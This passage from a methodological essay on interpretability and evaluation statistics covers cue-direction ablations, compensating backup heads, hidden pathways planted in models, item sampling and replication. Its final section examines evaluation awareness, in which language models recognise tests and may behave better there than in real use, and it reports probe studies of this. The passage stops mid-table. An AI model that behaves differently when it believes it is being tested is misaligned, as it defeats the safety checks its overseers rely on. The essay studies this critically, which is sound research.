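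Eftekharizadeh fixed the alignment by comparing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length. The cue-specific effect was then −0.0009, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.020 to 0.011. A sham condition, in which the expert recommended an option that did not exist, gave a clear generic effect of −0.053 and a cue-specific effect of almost zero.

**A recovered direction.** The third test looked for directions in the activations that record which option the expert named. It treated the activations for question i with cue c as a sum,

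h = (part due to question i) + (part due to option c) + noise.

Subtracting the activations for one cue from those for another on the same question removes the question's contribution. Many such differences can be used to estimate a direction for each change from X to X′. On held-out questions, the fitted option effects explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in these differences (R²). Eftekharizadeh then intervened at the last token of the question, either erasing the direction or replacing the activations' component along it with the one from the X′ run.

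Two control directions went through the same interventions. One was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The other was fitted in the same way as the cue direction, but with the option labels scrambled separately for each training question. To pass, the cue direction's effect had to differ clearly from zero, and the control had to produce clearly less than half of that effect. The control's effect also had to be no more than a tenth of the effect of rewriting the cue.

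| Model | Effect of erasing the cue direction | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02% (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012% (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00% (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047% (0.020 to 0.075) |

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of rewriting the cue, with 95 per cent intervals. None of the first three models passed. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect. Qwen3-8B showed a statistically detectable effect, but it was about a ten-thousandth the size of the effect of rewriting the cue.

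### The direction fitted to scrambled labels

In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, and erasing it had a clear effect of 0.28 per cent. Erasing a random direction moved the probabilities slightly the other way. Specificity against that control was 0.32 to 0.38 per cent in three repetitions with new control directions, and every interval excluded zero. From this control alone, one would conclude that the explanation depends on the cue information along this direction.

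Directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. Larger edits cannot explain this, because the typical edit along these directions was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the edit along the cue direction. Most of the effect therefore did not require a direction fitted to the correct labels. Specificity fell to between 0.07 and 0.11 per cent, and one of the three intervals included zero. Some specific effect may remain, but the model failed the test because the control could account for more than half of the total effect.

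This control may be too strict. Scrambling changes the labels, but the fit still uses the same measured differences, and an R² of 0.95 means that the cue produced nearly all of the variation in them. A scrambled direction is therefore largely a mixture of real cue differences. The edit sizes for the related Llama-3.2-1B support this. Changing the cue from X to X′ moved the activations along the scrambled direction about 36 to 39 per cent as far as along the cue direction, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for a random direction. Erasing a scrambled direction may therefore remove some cue information too. Eftekharizadeh treats the control as a stress test and doesn't claim that it isolates the cue's identity, but gives a different reason: scrambling also changes which pairs of options occur together in the training data.

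### A pass with unequal edits

Llama-3.2-1B met the conditions when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue direction. The scrambled control reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of the effect, and the random control 1 to 4 per cent. The result held in all three repetitions.

An audit of the edit sizes weakened this result. All the directions have length 1, but the size of a replacement depends on how far apart the two runs lie along the direction. Edits along the cue direction were nearly three times as large as those along the scrambled control and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, equally large edits would have raised the scrambled control's share to roughly 40 to 65 per cent, and the model might well have failed.

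The imbalance is hard to avoid because activations move along a cue-tracking direction when the cue changes, so replacement makes a larger edit there than along a control direction. To match the sizes, a researcher would have to shrink the cue's edit or enlarge the control's edit beyond what a change of cue normally produces. Eftekharizadeh left this for another study and did not rescale the results.

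The results for all four models have another ambiguity. The answer stayed at X, so changing the cue to X′ changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. Any change in the explanation might be due to the disagreement alone.

### Why a failed control means "not established"

When an intervention fails its control, researchers have no good evidence that the model used the information in the tested way, but the model may still have used it. Eftekharizadeh changed one direction, at one token, in one early layer. The cue was easiest to read in that layer, but the model may use it in a different one. The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, so the explaining stage could still read it directly.

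Rewriting the cue while holding the answer fixed changed the explanation's first-word probabilities, which shows that the explanation depended on something about the cue. The effect was small. For Qwen3-1.7B the difference was 0.074 nats, on a measure that is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. The effect could come from the expert's agreement or disagreement with the answer, and none of the three internal methods found a cue-specific route for it.

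A negative result also depends on how sensitive the measurement is. Eftekharizadeh's models always chose the most probable next word, so a small shift in probability usually left the text unchanged. In one set of 2,010 measurements on Llama-3.2-3B's explanations, 1,987 showed an effect of exactly zero. These zeros are weak evidence about whether the underlying probabilities moved. The result supports a narrow statement, such as "erasing this direction at the end of the question did not produce a cue-specific effect that passed the test."

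### When other components compensate

Ablation can miss a component's contribution because other components make up for its loss. Deleting a user's remark can similarly leave an answer unchanged when a textbook passage supports the same answer, but with ablation the redundancy is inside the model.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a well-studied example in which a model has to decide which of two names comes next. It reports that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 on the model's internal scoring scale. Ablating three attention heads known to promote the correct name lowers the lead by only 0.28, or 11 per cent, because eight backup heads compensate. Without knowing about the backup heads, one could wrongly conclude from the small drop that the three heads hardly matter.

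To find backups of this kind, a researcher can ablate each remaining component twice, once with the original heads in place and once with them removed. Ablating a backup has little effect in the first case and a large effect in the second, while ablating an irrelevant component has little effect in either. As a check, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the original heads but holds the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they cannot respond to the loss. The lead then falls sharply, which shows that the change in the backups' output had been sustaining the behaviour.

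*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is always present and that an ablation reveals it, although the word "backup" suggests that these heads lie idle until something breaks. Suppose a head adds 2 units to the score of the correct name, and a later component normally subtracts 0.75 units for every unit the head adds. Removing the head takes away 2 units but also ends a subtraction of 1.5, so the score falls by only 0.5 without anything in the model having to detect the damage.

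On this view, setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value from another prompt makes the same change at different strengths, so the results can differ. A researcher who reports only one of them may understate the component's importance. Compensation by later components also affects control edits. If these components offset the main edit and the control edit by different amounts, subtracting one effect from the other will not cancel the distortion.

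### When activations leave their normal range

Interventions can also make a model appear to work in a way it doesn't. Patching and steering may produce activations that no real prompt would, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching can easily produce activations outside the normal distribution. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, moved activations away from their normal distribution.

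Some of these departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and an added vector v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and that step's output is unchanged. Others may activate a pathway that ordinary prompts never trigger, and the intervention can then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

It is usually impossible to tell when this has happened, because nobody knows the model's real mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got round this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Each pathway contained units that computed

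max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the activity reaching the unit, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The units therefore output zero on every normal prompt, but could switch on during an intervention. Switching the pathway off showed which interventions had depended on it.

On a task where the model chose "he" or "she", two common measures of how far edited activations lie from normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. These interventions often left activations closer to normal than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the decision, while a genuine success often needed a larger edit.

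This is a problem for automatic warnings based on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations when their Mahalanobis distance from normal is above 2. This distance accounts for how much the activations usually vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, a measure of the same type had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. The cutoff is also questionable, because normally distributed activations with 1,000 dimensions typically have a distance of about √1,000, or 32. Unless the library rescales the distance, a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly everything.

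Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning each intervention while keeping every later neuron they examined within its range on normal prompts that lead to the same answer. If the decision weakened, it had depended on abnormal activity. The test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

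Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially likely to find hidden pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more detectable kind of planted pathway, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes of standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that the problem is rare, but the same check caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron activations was unusual. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, which sometimes succeeded on subject–verb agreement even when Liu and Chen barred it from the direction it had first found and from the activations' main direction of variation. In 49 of these 154 successes, the decision depended heavily on neurons outside their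 normal range. Without a planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen could not confirm that these successes had used the wrong mechanism.

### Stating exactly what an intervention estimated

Joshi and colleagues argue that any claim about a model's internal workings should state three things: the quantity estimated (the *estimand*), the interventions it refers to, and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. For the scrambled-label result, the statement might look like this:

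| What to state | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | The average movement in the explanation's first-word probabilities, relative to the effect of rewriting the cue |
| Intervention | Erasing one fitted direction at the last token of the question, in layer 2 |
| Explanations not separated | The explanation draws on which option the expert named; it draws on whether the expert agreed with the answer; erasing almost any direction fitted to these differences has a similar effect |

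The sentence "The explanation uses the model's representation of the cue" would hide all of this. Such wording seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the study is better evidence that claims can be misread than of how often their conclusions are false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the related statistical point that if two hypotheses predict the same observations, those observations cannot show which is correct.

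Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others the more pragmatic view that researchers should choose tasks where success would serve their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to give fewer needless refusals may only need to know that steering achieves this without unacceptable side effects. I think this view is right when the claim is only about control under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is weak evidence of what happens elsewhere unless it rules out internal explanations that would fail there.

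Their demands are harder to meet for the claim that a component is *necessary*, which they class as a counterfactual claim about a particular case. Such a claim requires a model of what stays fixed. A researcher can't go back and withhold a patient's treatment, but can rerun a language model on the same prompt without the component, which makes the counterfactual easier to test. The choice of what stays fixed still matters. In the example with the two names, removing the three heads lowers the lead by 11 per cent if the backups are free to respond, and by much more if the researcher holds them at their usual outputs. Both figures are correct, so anyone stating how much the model needs those heads has to specify which figure they mean.

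## What does replication on new items add, and how many items does it take?

An experimenter may find that the remark "I think it's B" shifts a chatbot's answers on ten chemistry questions. To claim that such remarks shift its answers to chemistry questions in general, the experimenter has to treat the ten as a sample from a larger set. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about his own field in "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy" (1973). Suppose a study finds that people read twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. Psychologists usually tested such a result against the variation between people, but not against the variation between words. A significant difference then meant that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. But a few unusual words could have produced the difference, so other nouns and verbs might not show it.

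Clark wanted analyses to treat words as *random*, meaning sampled from a population, as participants are. If an analysis treats them as *fixed*, its results apply only to the words tested. The same choice arises for the questions in a language model test.

Psychologists have objected to treating items as random in every study, partly because researchers usually write items or pick them by hand rather than drawing them at random, so it is unclear which population the items represent. But participants are mostly volunteers, who aren't a random sample either. Treating items as random is still useful for estimating how much the result would vary if the same researchers made another set of items in the same way. Anyone who generalises to new items from an analysis that treats items as fixed is assuming that the result would not vary at all.

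Some claims concern a fixed set of items. If a school wants to know whether remarks sway a chatbot on the forty questions of one exam, it can test all forty instead of sampling questions, but its conclusion must then name that exam.

Treating items as random also widens the margin of error, so a study may miss a real effect. The extra uncertainty exists whether or not the analysis includes it, and testing more items reduces it. Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that researchers often don't need Clark's correction if they match their items closely or use the same items in both conditions. Pairing removes differences in difficulty between conditions, but the size of the effect can still vary from one item to the next.

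### More responses or more items?

A calculation shows how much each kind of variation matters. Let the true effects d_i have mean μ and variance t² across the population of items. The experimenter tests n items, with k responses per item in each condition. Each response scores 1 if it gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, and s² is the variance of a single score.

1. The share of k responses that give the suggested answer has variance s²/k.
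2. The estimated effect on an item is the difference between two such shares. Their random errors are independent, so the variances add up to 2s²/k.
3. The item's true effect also differs from μ, with variance t². The estimate for a randomly drawn item therefore has variance t² + 2s²/k around μ.
4. Averaging over n independent items divides this by n.

The variance of the mean effect D is therefore

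Var(D) = t²/n + 2s²/(nk).

Its square root is the standard error. More responses per item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. The table assumes t = 0.3, meaning that effects typically differ from their mean by about 30 percentage points, and s² = 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no response can have. Each design uses 2,000 responses in total.

| Items | Responses per item and condition | t²/n | 2s²/(nk) | Standard error |
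|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.00900 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00090 | 0.0005 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 0.024 |

If the estimated effect is 15 percentage points, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to 34 points with 10 items, and from about 8 to 22 points with 100. Unlimited responses on the same ten items would lower the standard error only to 0.3/√10, or 0.095.

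For a claim about those ten items alone, the first term drops out and the standard error is √0.0005, or 0.022. The same data therefore support a precise claim about the ten items but only a very imprecise one about similar items. A researcher who uses 0.022 as the standard error for the general claim commits Clark's fallacy.

By this formula, one response per item is always the most efficient choice, but it ignores the cost of writing and checking items. If each item costs as much as c responses, the best number of responses per item and condition is

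k = (s/t)√c.

With the values above and c = 36, k is (0.5/0.3) × 6 = 10. Estimating t also requires repeated responses, because the observed variation between items includes random error. A researcher can subtract that error, 2s²/k, from the observed variance.

We can now work out how many items a study needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs roughly

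n = 7.84 × (t² + 2s²/k) / δ².

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², as in the earlier calculation for probes. With ten responses per item and condition, detecting an effect of 15 points takes about 49 items, 10 points about 110, and 5 points about 440. If the effect were the same on every item, t would be zero and far fewer items would be enough.

### Ten claims, then sixty

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a test on ten items. AI assistants' memory systems shorten notes to save space and may drop the words that mark a claim as a rumour. Kwon tested whether those words survive better in a label, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", than in brackets after the claim. Each claim appeared in both forms, among the same filler notes. One model call compressed the notes, and a second, which saw only the compressed version, judged whether the claim was stated as fact, qualified,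 or left out.

| Claims tested | Model | Advantage of labels (95% interval) | Claims favouring labels and brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, all about office work | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points (includes zero) | – |
| Ten, all about office work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7 points (includes zero) | – |
| Sixty, of seven kinds | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.8 points (10.8 to 20.6) | 37 and 2 |
| Sixty, of seven kinds | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3 points (8.9 to 21.9) | 30 and 8 |
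| Sixty new ones, of the same seven kinds | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 points (11.4 to 20.0) | 38 and 1 |

In the sixty-claim tests, each claim contributed six responses per form, three at each of two tight length limits. That makes 360 pairs per model, but Kwon computed the intervals over the sixty claims because responses about the same claim are not independent.

An early draft concluded from the ten claims that the effect disappeared when each claim counted only once. It also concluded, from tests that included looser limits, that labels helped Haiku and Opus models but not Sonnet models. The larger set contradicted both conclusions. The second error is more instructive because a difference between models looks like a discovery, and people want to explain it.

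Chance could produce a result as low as the ten-claim one, but only rarely. The interval for Haiku over sixty claims implies a standard error of 2.5 points, so the measured effects varied between claims with a standard deviation of about 19 points. Ten such claims would give a standard error of about 6 points, which puts the early result of 3.7 about two standard errors below 15.8. The narrow subject matter may also have contributed. Kwon calls the ten claims a sample of a genre, and adding more claims about office work would have given a more precise answer about office work only.

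### What the claim can extend to

Repeating a test can mean asking the same questions again or changing almost everything about them. Each kind of change extends the claim in a different way.

| What is new | In the chemistry example | What a repeated effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Ask the same questions again. | The effect on these questions was not an accident of the model's random choices. |
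| Items | Write other chemistry questions. | The effect holds for questions made in the same way. |
| Templates | Write "I'd go for B", or put the remark before the question. | The effect does not depend on one wording or layout. |
| Contexts | Put the exchange after a different conversation. | The effect does not depend on one set of surrounding material. |
| Models | Test another company's chatbot. | The effect occurs in that model too. |

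Each of these can add its own term to the variance. If the effect varies between contexts with standard deviation u, and the study uses c contexts, the variance includes u²/c. With one context, this term stays at u² however many questions the researcher asks.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all these kinds of newness. They studied a failure in which bad advice on one topic in a prompt leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the same eight pieces of bad advice either as examples of an assistant's answers or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it further questions, and another model judged whether Gemini's answers were misaligned, for example because they told a lonely user to cut off their social support.

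The first experiments used a single set of eight pieces of advice. Liu and colleagues then drew ten sets of financial advice and ten of advice on extreme sports, with no overlap, and tested each on the same 64 questions. For finance, 30.6 per cent of answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as examples, compared with 0.6 per cent when it appeared as documents, a difference of 30.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19.8 to 41.1). For sports, the difference was 31.6 points (22.0 to 41.6).

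The difference was positive in all twenty sets, but it ranged from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports. Some of this range is random error in the responses. Even so, a study with only one finance set could have reported an effect of 11 points or of 41, and its data would not have shown how much the effect varies between sets.

The number of sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If presentation had no effect, each set's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that all ten have the same sign would then be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, which is the p-value Liu and colleagues report. With five sets, it would be 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, so the result could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, no matter how many questions the researchers asked about each set.

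The replication used 35 new questions from another public collection and four new layouts fixed in advance. The difference was positive for both topics in every layout, ranging from 51 to 68 points. It was nearly twice as large as the original difference of about 30 points because the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out undesirable traits. The effect kept its direction on the new questions but not its size, so the original estimate applies only to the original questions.

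Among the other models tested, Grok 4.1 also showed a clear effect, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Testing Gemini on any number of new sets could not have revealed this. Models are also hard to treat as a random sample, because there are few of them and many are similar, so it is usually better to report each one separately.

An effect that replicates in a second model may have a different cause there. In Kwon's study, the total advantage of labels over brackets was nearly the same for Haiku and Sonnet. But stating the source and certainty in full sentences, rather than in short phrases outside brackets, helped Haiku by 12.5 points and Sonnet by only 0.6. So the most obvious explanation for the advantage did not replicate on the second model, even though the advantage did.

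One study may need several kinds of new item. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented people and simulated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for each. A model then derived facts from the records, some of them using the person's own definitions, such as who counts as an important contact. The researchers found that noticing a change in the records or definitions helps more when the system can also work out the correct new value. They report that this holds both for new people and for definitions held out of the main study. Every simulated person has the same six kinds of definition, so adding even a thousand people would still test only those six.

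### Freezing the design

New items are a fair test only if the researcher doesn't adjust the test to suit them. *Freezing* a design means deciding everything that could change the conclusion before seeing any results on the new items. This includes which items to exclude, the wording of the prompt, the model and its settings, the number of responses, the scoring rule, and the result that would count as failure.

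Suppose a researcher tries twenty wordings of a remark, none of which has any effect, and measures each with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best wording will appear to shift the answers by about 7 points on average. If the researcher then tests only that wording, once, on new items, the expected measured effect is zero. If the researcher instead tries all twenty again on the new items and reports the best, that wording will again appear to have an effect on average.

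A *held-out set* is a group of items that the researcher sets aside at the start and examines only after making every choice, which guards against tailoring the test to the development items. It works only once, because if the researcher revises the prompt after seeing the held-out results and tests again, the set has become part of development. The held-out items also come from the same source as the others, so they can show that the researcher avoided such tailoring, but not that the effect extends to a different kind of item.

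In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) shows how much selection can matter. Shan tested whether a change in a model's activations that turns "next" into "previous" for one set of symbols, such as the numbers 0 to 15, does the same for another, such as the letters a to p. Shan fixed 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol sets and operations in advance. Five passed on the first set of data and three on a confirmation set sealed until then, but only one passed on both. Shan counted all 36 when correcting for multiple tests, including those that did not qualify for measurement.

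Shan later repeated the test of the surviving combination with different software, using the same model and layers, and all twelve effect estimates matched. This is good evidence against a programming error in one of the packages, but it doesn't extend the claim to other models, symbols or operations.

*Preregistration* makes a freeze checkable by putting the plan on a dated record that the researcher can't quietly change. Kwon had written fifty of the first sixty claims after the disappointing result with ten, and so might have written claims that suited the hypothesis, perhaps unintentionally. Kwon therefore wrote sixty more and published them with a prediction before running any. The prediction would fail if a test that counted only the direction of each claim's difference gave p ≥ 0.05. The predicted size would fail if the average difference fell outside 8 to 25 points. The plan also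 ruled out adding conditions or runs afterwards. The average difference was 15.6 points, with 38 claims favouring labels, 1 favouring brackets and the rest tied.

The repeat makes it unlikely that the effect came from choosing claims after seeing which ones worked. But Kwon also wrote the new claims, to the same specification, and used the same model to judge the results. Repeating an experiment with the same method doesn't correct a flawed measurement or an intervention that changed two things at once. Kwon judged 50 of the stored memories by hand and disagreed with the model on 1 of the 26 with labels and 6 of the 24 with brackets. This imbalance could create or hide part of an effect. Hand and model judgements both gave an advantage of about 21 points in this sample, but the sample was too small to rule out a large distortion.

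Preregistration also can't make a poor test informative, as Sion's preregistered test with an unreliable probe showed.

### Near-duplicates

The variance formula assumes independent items. If a set of 100 questions consists of 20 originals with five paraphrases each, the paraphrases mostly repeat the same information. Let m be the number of versions in each family and ρ the correlation between the effects on two versions. The first term of the variance then becomes

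(t²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

When m = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the factor is 4.2. With 100 questions and ten responses to each, the standard error rises from 0.037 to 0.065, and the 100 questions represent the population about as well as 24 independent ones.

Near-duplicates do more harm when they fall on both sides of a split. If a held-out question is a paraphrase of one used to develop the prompt, success on it may only show that the prompt suits the original. Researchers therefore need to assign each family of near-duplicates to one side, and to define the families before seeing the results.

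Liu and colleagues checked for this problem in their original questions. They removed every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or acute vulnerability, which left 35. Several of these were variants of each other, so they grouped the 35 into 16 families by their text alone and gave each family equal weight. The finance effect barely changed, from 27.4 to 27.9 points, but its interval widened from 14.9–41.4 to 13.1–45.4. For the separate test on new questions, they also excluded two questions they had already used to develop the templates.

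### A gain that came from two models

An average effect can replicate even when most of the systems tested show no effect. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on economic analyses. Each model read about a real study, chose a design for estimating a causal effect, and wrote code to apply it to 20 synthetic datasets that matched the study's structure. In a second run, each model instead received a reference design and technical conventions, such as how to calculate the standard error. The researchers counted how often the code came close to both the reference estimate and its standard error.

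The researchers first used 23 studies. After analysing the results, they built six more under a stricter procedure that they had fixed in advance.

| Studies | Own design, all models | Reference design, all models | Own design, without Claude | Reference design, without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 23 | 15.0% | 51.5% | 9.3% | 39.4% |
| First four new ones | 8.3% | 22.2% | 2.7% | 12.5% |
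| Last two new ones | 1.1% | 28.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Across all six new studies, the success rate rose from 6.1 to 24.1 per cent, the same direction as in the original finding. But in the last two studies, the whole gain came from the two Claude models in the panel. With the reference design, the Claude models succeeded on all 80 of their datasets, while the other models succeeded on none of their 200.

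Agents built on Claude models had prepared the reference designs and conventions, so the two Claude models may share habits with the agents that wrote the references, or they may simply be better at the task. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. Most of the other models' code also failed to run, so their score of zero is little evidence of whether a better design would have helped them if the code had run.

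The 280 datasets behind the last row came from only two studies. As with repeated responses, more datasets per study would make the result more precise for those two studies but add hardly any information about others.

The first four studies also show why freezing matters. Models from different companies gave identical wrong estimates, a sign that the instructions left some convention unspecified. The researchers added the missing conventions and reran the reference condition, which raised its success rate from 22.2 to 39.8 per cent. They used the lower figure in the pooled result because they had made the additions after seeing the answers. For the last two studies, they settled all the conventions before running any model.

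### Recurrence and stability

A finding can recur on new items and still depend on how the researcher set up the test. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, studied a variant of chess in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. On each turn, the model named pieces that might hold the opponent's hidden role and gave a probability for each. Joshi scored each probability by its squared difference from 1 for the right piece or from 0 for any other, then subtracted the score of an even guess across all the opponent's pieces. A positive result means the model did worse than the even guess. For example, if the model gives 90 per cent to a wrong piece, it scores 0.81 on that piece, while an even guess among ten pieces gives it 10 per cent and scores 0.01.

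An earlier study found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the even guess. The original configuration is the software, prompt and settings of that study. Joshi also built a new configuration.

| Model | Configuration | Games | Score compared with an even guess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Original, earlier games | 60 | +0.0696 (0.0428 to 0.0937) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Original, new games | 100 | +0.0530 (0.0329 to 0.0714) |
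| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Rebuilt, same day as the new games | 100 | +0.0101 (−0.0036 to 0.0234) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Rebuilt, separate run | 150 | +0.0242 (0.0108 to 0.0363) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Rebuilt | 150 | −0.0131 (−0.0155 to −0.0108) |

On new games with the original configuration, the model again did clearly worse than the even guess, so the earlier result was not specific to the first 60 games.

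On the same day, under the same model name, the rebuilt configuration lowered the score by 0.0429, with an interval from 0.0182 to 0.0667. Much of the original deficit therefore depended on the configuration. Joshi changed six things at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The changes included how much the model could reason first and whether it chose its move and stated its beliefs in one request or two. He also ran the two configurations one after the other, so the provider's service could have changed between runs.

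The interval for the same-day test of the rebuilt configuration includes zero, but the deficit may still have been present. The separate run of 150 games with the same model and configuration showed a clear deficit, and the two intervals overlap, so the runs could easily have measured the same effect.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the next model tested, did better than the even guess under the rebuilt configuration. It differs from the earlier model in both release and product tier, so the result does not isolate the effect of a newer version. The sizes of the two effects are also hard to compare, because the score averages only over the pieces a model names, and Gemini 3.7 named about 8.4 pieces per scored turn while Gemini 3.1 named about 4.5. The opposite signs of the effects are therefore more informative than the gap between them.

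If Joshi had tested only Gemini 3.7 with the rebuilt configuration, he would have found the opposite of the original result without knowing whether the model or the configuration was responsible. He separated the two by first rerunning the old test on the old model. Such a rerun is not always possible with a model that runs on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw the model or change it without changing its name. Joshi therefore recommends that researchers report the model's name, when they tested it, how they measured the result and which settings they used.

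## Does a model behave differently because it recognises a test?

Developers test language models before release, partly to find out whether they refuse harmful requests. The results are useful only if the models behave much the same in real use. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, and the worry is that a model with this ability behaves better under test than it will later. This worry combines four claims:

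1. Test prompts contain cues that they are tests.
2. The model registers these cues, so that its internal state marks the situation as a test.
3. Framing the same request as a test or as real use changes how the model behaves.
4. The framing changes the behaviour because it changes whether the model registers a test.

The first two claims are about availability. The third is that the model uses the framing, and the fourth is that it uses one particular internal state. Each may hold for only some prompts and models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on all four from up to 37 open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

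### Telling tests from real use

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real conversations, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, where guessing gives 0.5. Human readers had scored 0.819 on similar transcripts. The transcripts therefore contain cues that many models can use when asked. Training models to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

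Companies' leading models do better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 transcripts to 12 models, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. When six models judged real-use transcripts written by one another, the writer's identity explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in the scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. This is a confound, because if the real conversations in a collection come mostly from one model and the tests from others, a judge can score well by recognising a writing style.

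Both studies asked the model directly whether a transcript was a test. When asked, a model may notice something that it would not have noticed while doing the task.

Probes avoid the question by reading the model's activations. Nayan and colleagues trained one on Gemma2-9B-Instruct to separate test prompts from real-use prompts, then tried it on three rewritten versions of held-out prompts:

| Version of the prompts | Model's answers correct | Probe AUROC |
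|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Added demand for a set output format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| Added statement that the model is under test | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| The same statement, with a passage on how training changes models | 33.8% | 0.991 |

The paper concludes that the rewrites destroy the model's answer but not its internal record of whether it is being tested. This result comes from one model, and the rewrites tested the probe only weakly. All three added text before or after the prompt, apparently leaving in place the wording that the probe had learned to sort. Since the two sets of prompts differ in their text, their activations had to differ too. A probe can score 0.99 by separating the sets by topic or style, and the paper gives no score for a text-only classifier on the same prompts.

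The fall in the model's accuracy is also ambiguous. Two of the rewrites included a statement that the model was under test, but the correct answers stayed the same. A model that believed the statement would mislabel real-use prompts as tests. The first of these rewrites did lower Gemma's accuracy on real-use prompts by 57 points and raise it on test prompts by 27.5 points. Belief can't explain the whole fall, because a model that called every prompt a test would still be right half the time, and Gemma's accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent.

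A simpler probe, based on the difference between average activations, scored near chance on these prompts. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence that the main probe had not memorised individual items. But a probe too simple to memorise items would score near chance whether or not the main probe had memorised them, so testing on held-out prompts is the better safeguard. In a wider survey of 35 models using the simpler kind of probe, each model's best layer scored between 0.60 and 0.86, while its average over all layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.66. Some of the best scores are probably higher partly because they were selected from up to 47 layers.

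These results support the claim that a trained classifier can distinguish between two sets of prompts using the model's activations, but they do not show that the model recognises either set as a test.

### Changing the frame

To test whether framing matters, Nayan and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 tasks twice, once framed as real and once as hypothetical.

| Response | Framed as real | Framed as hypothetical |
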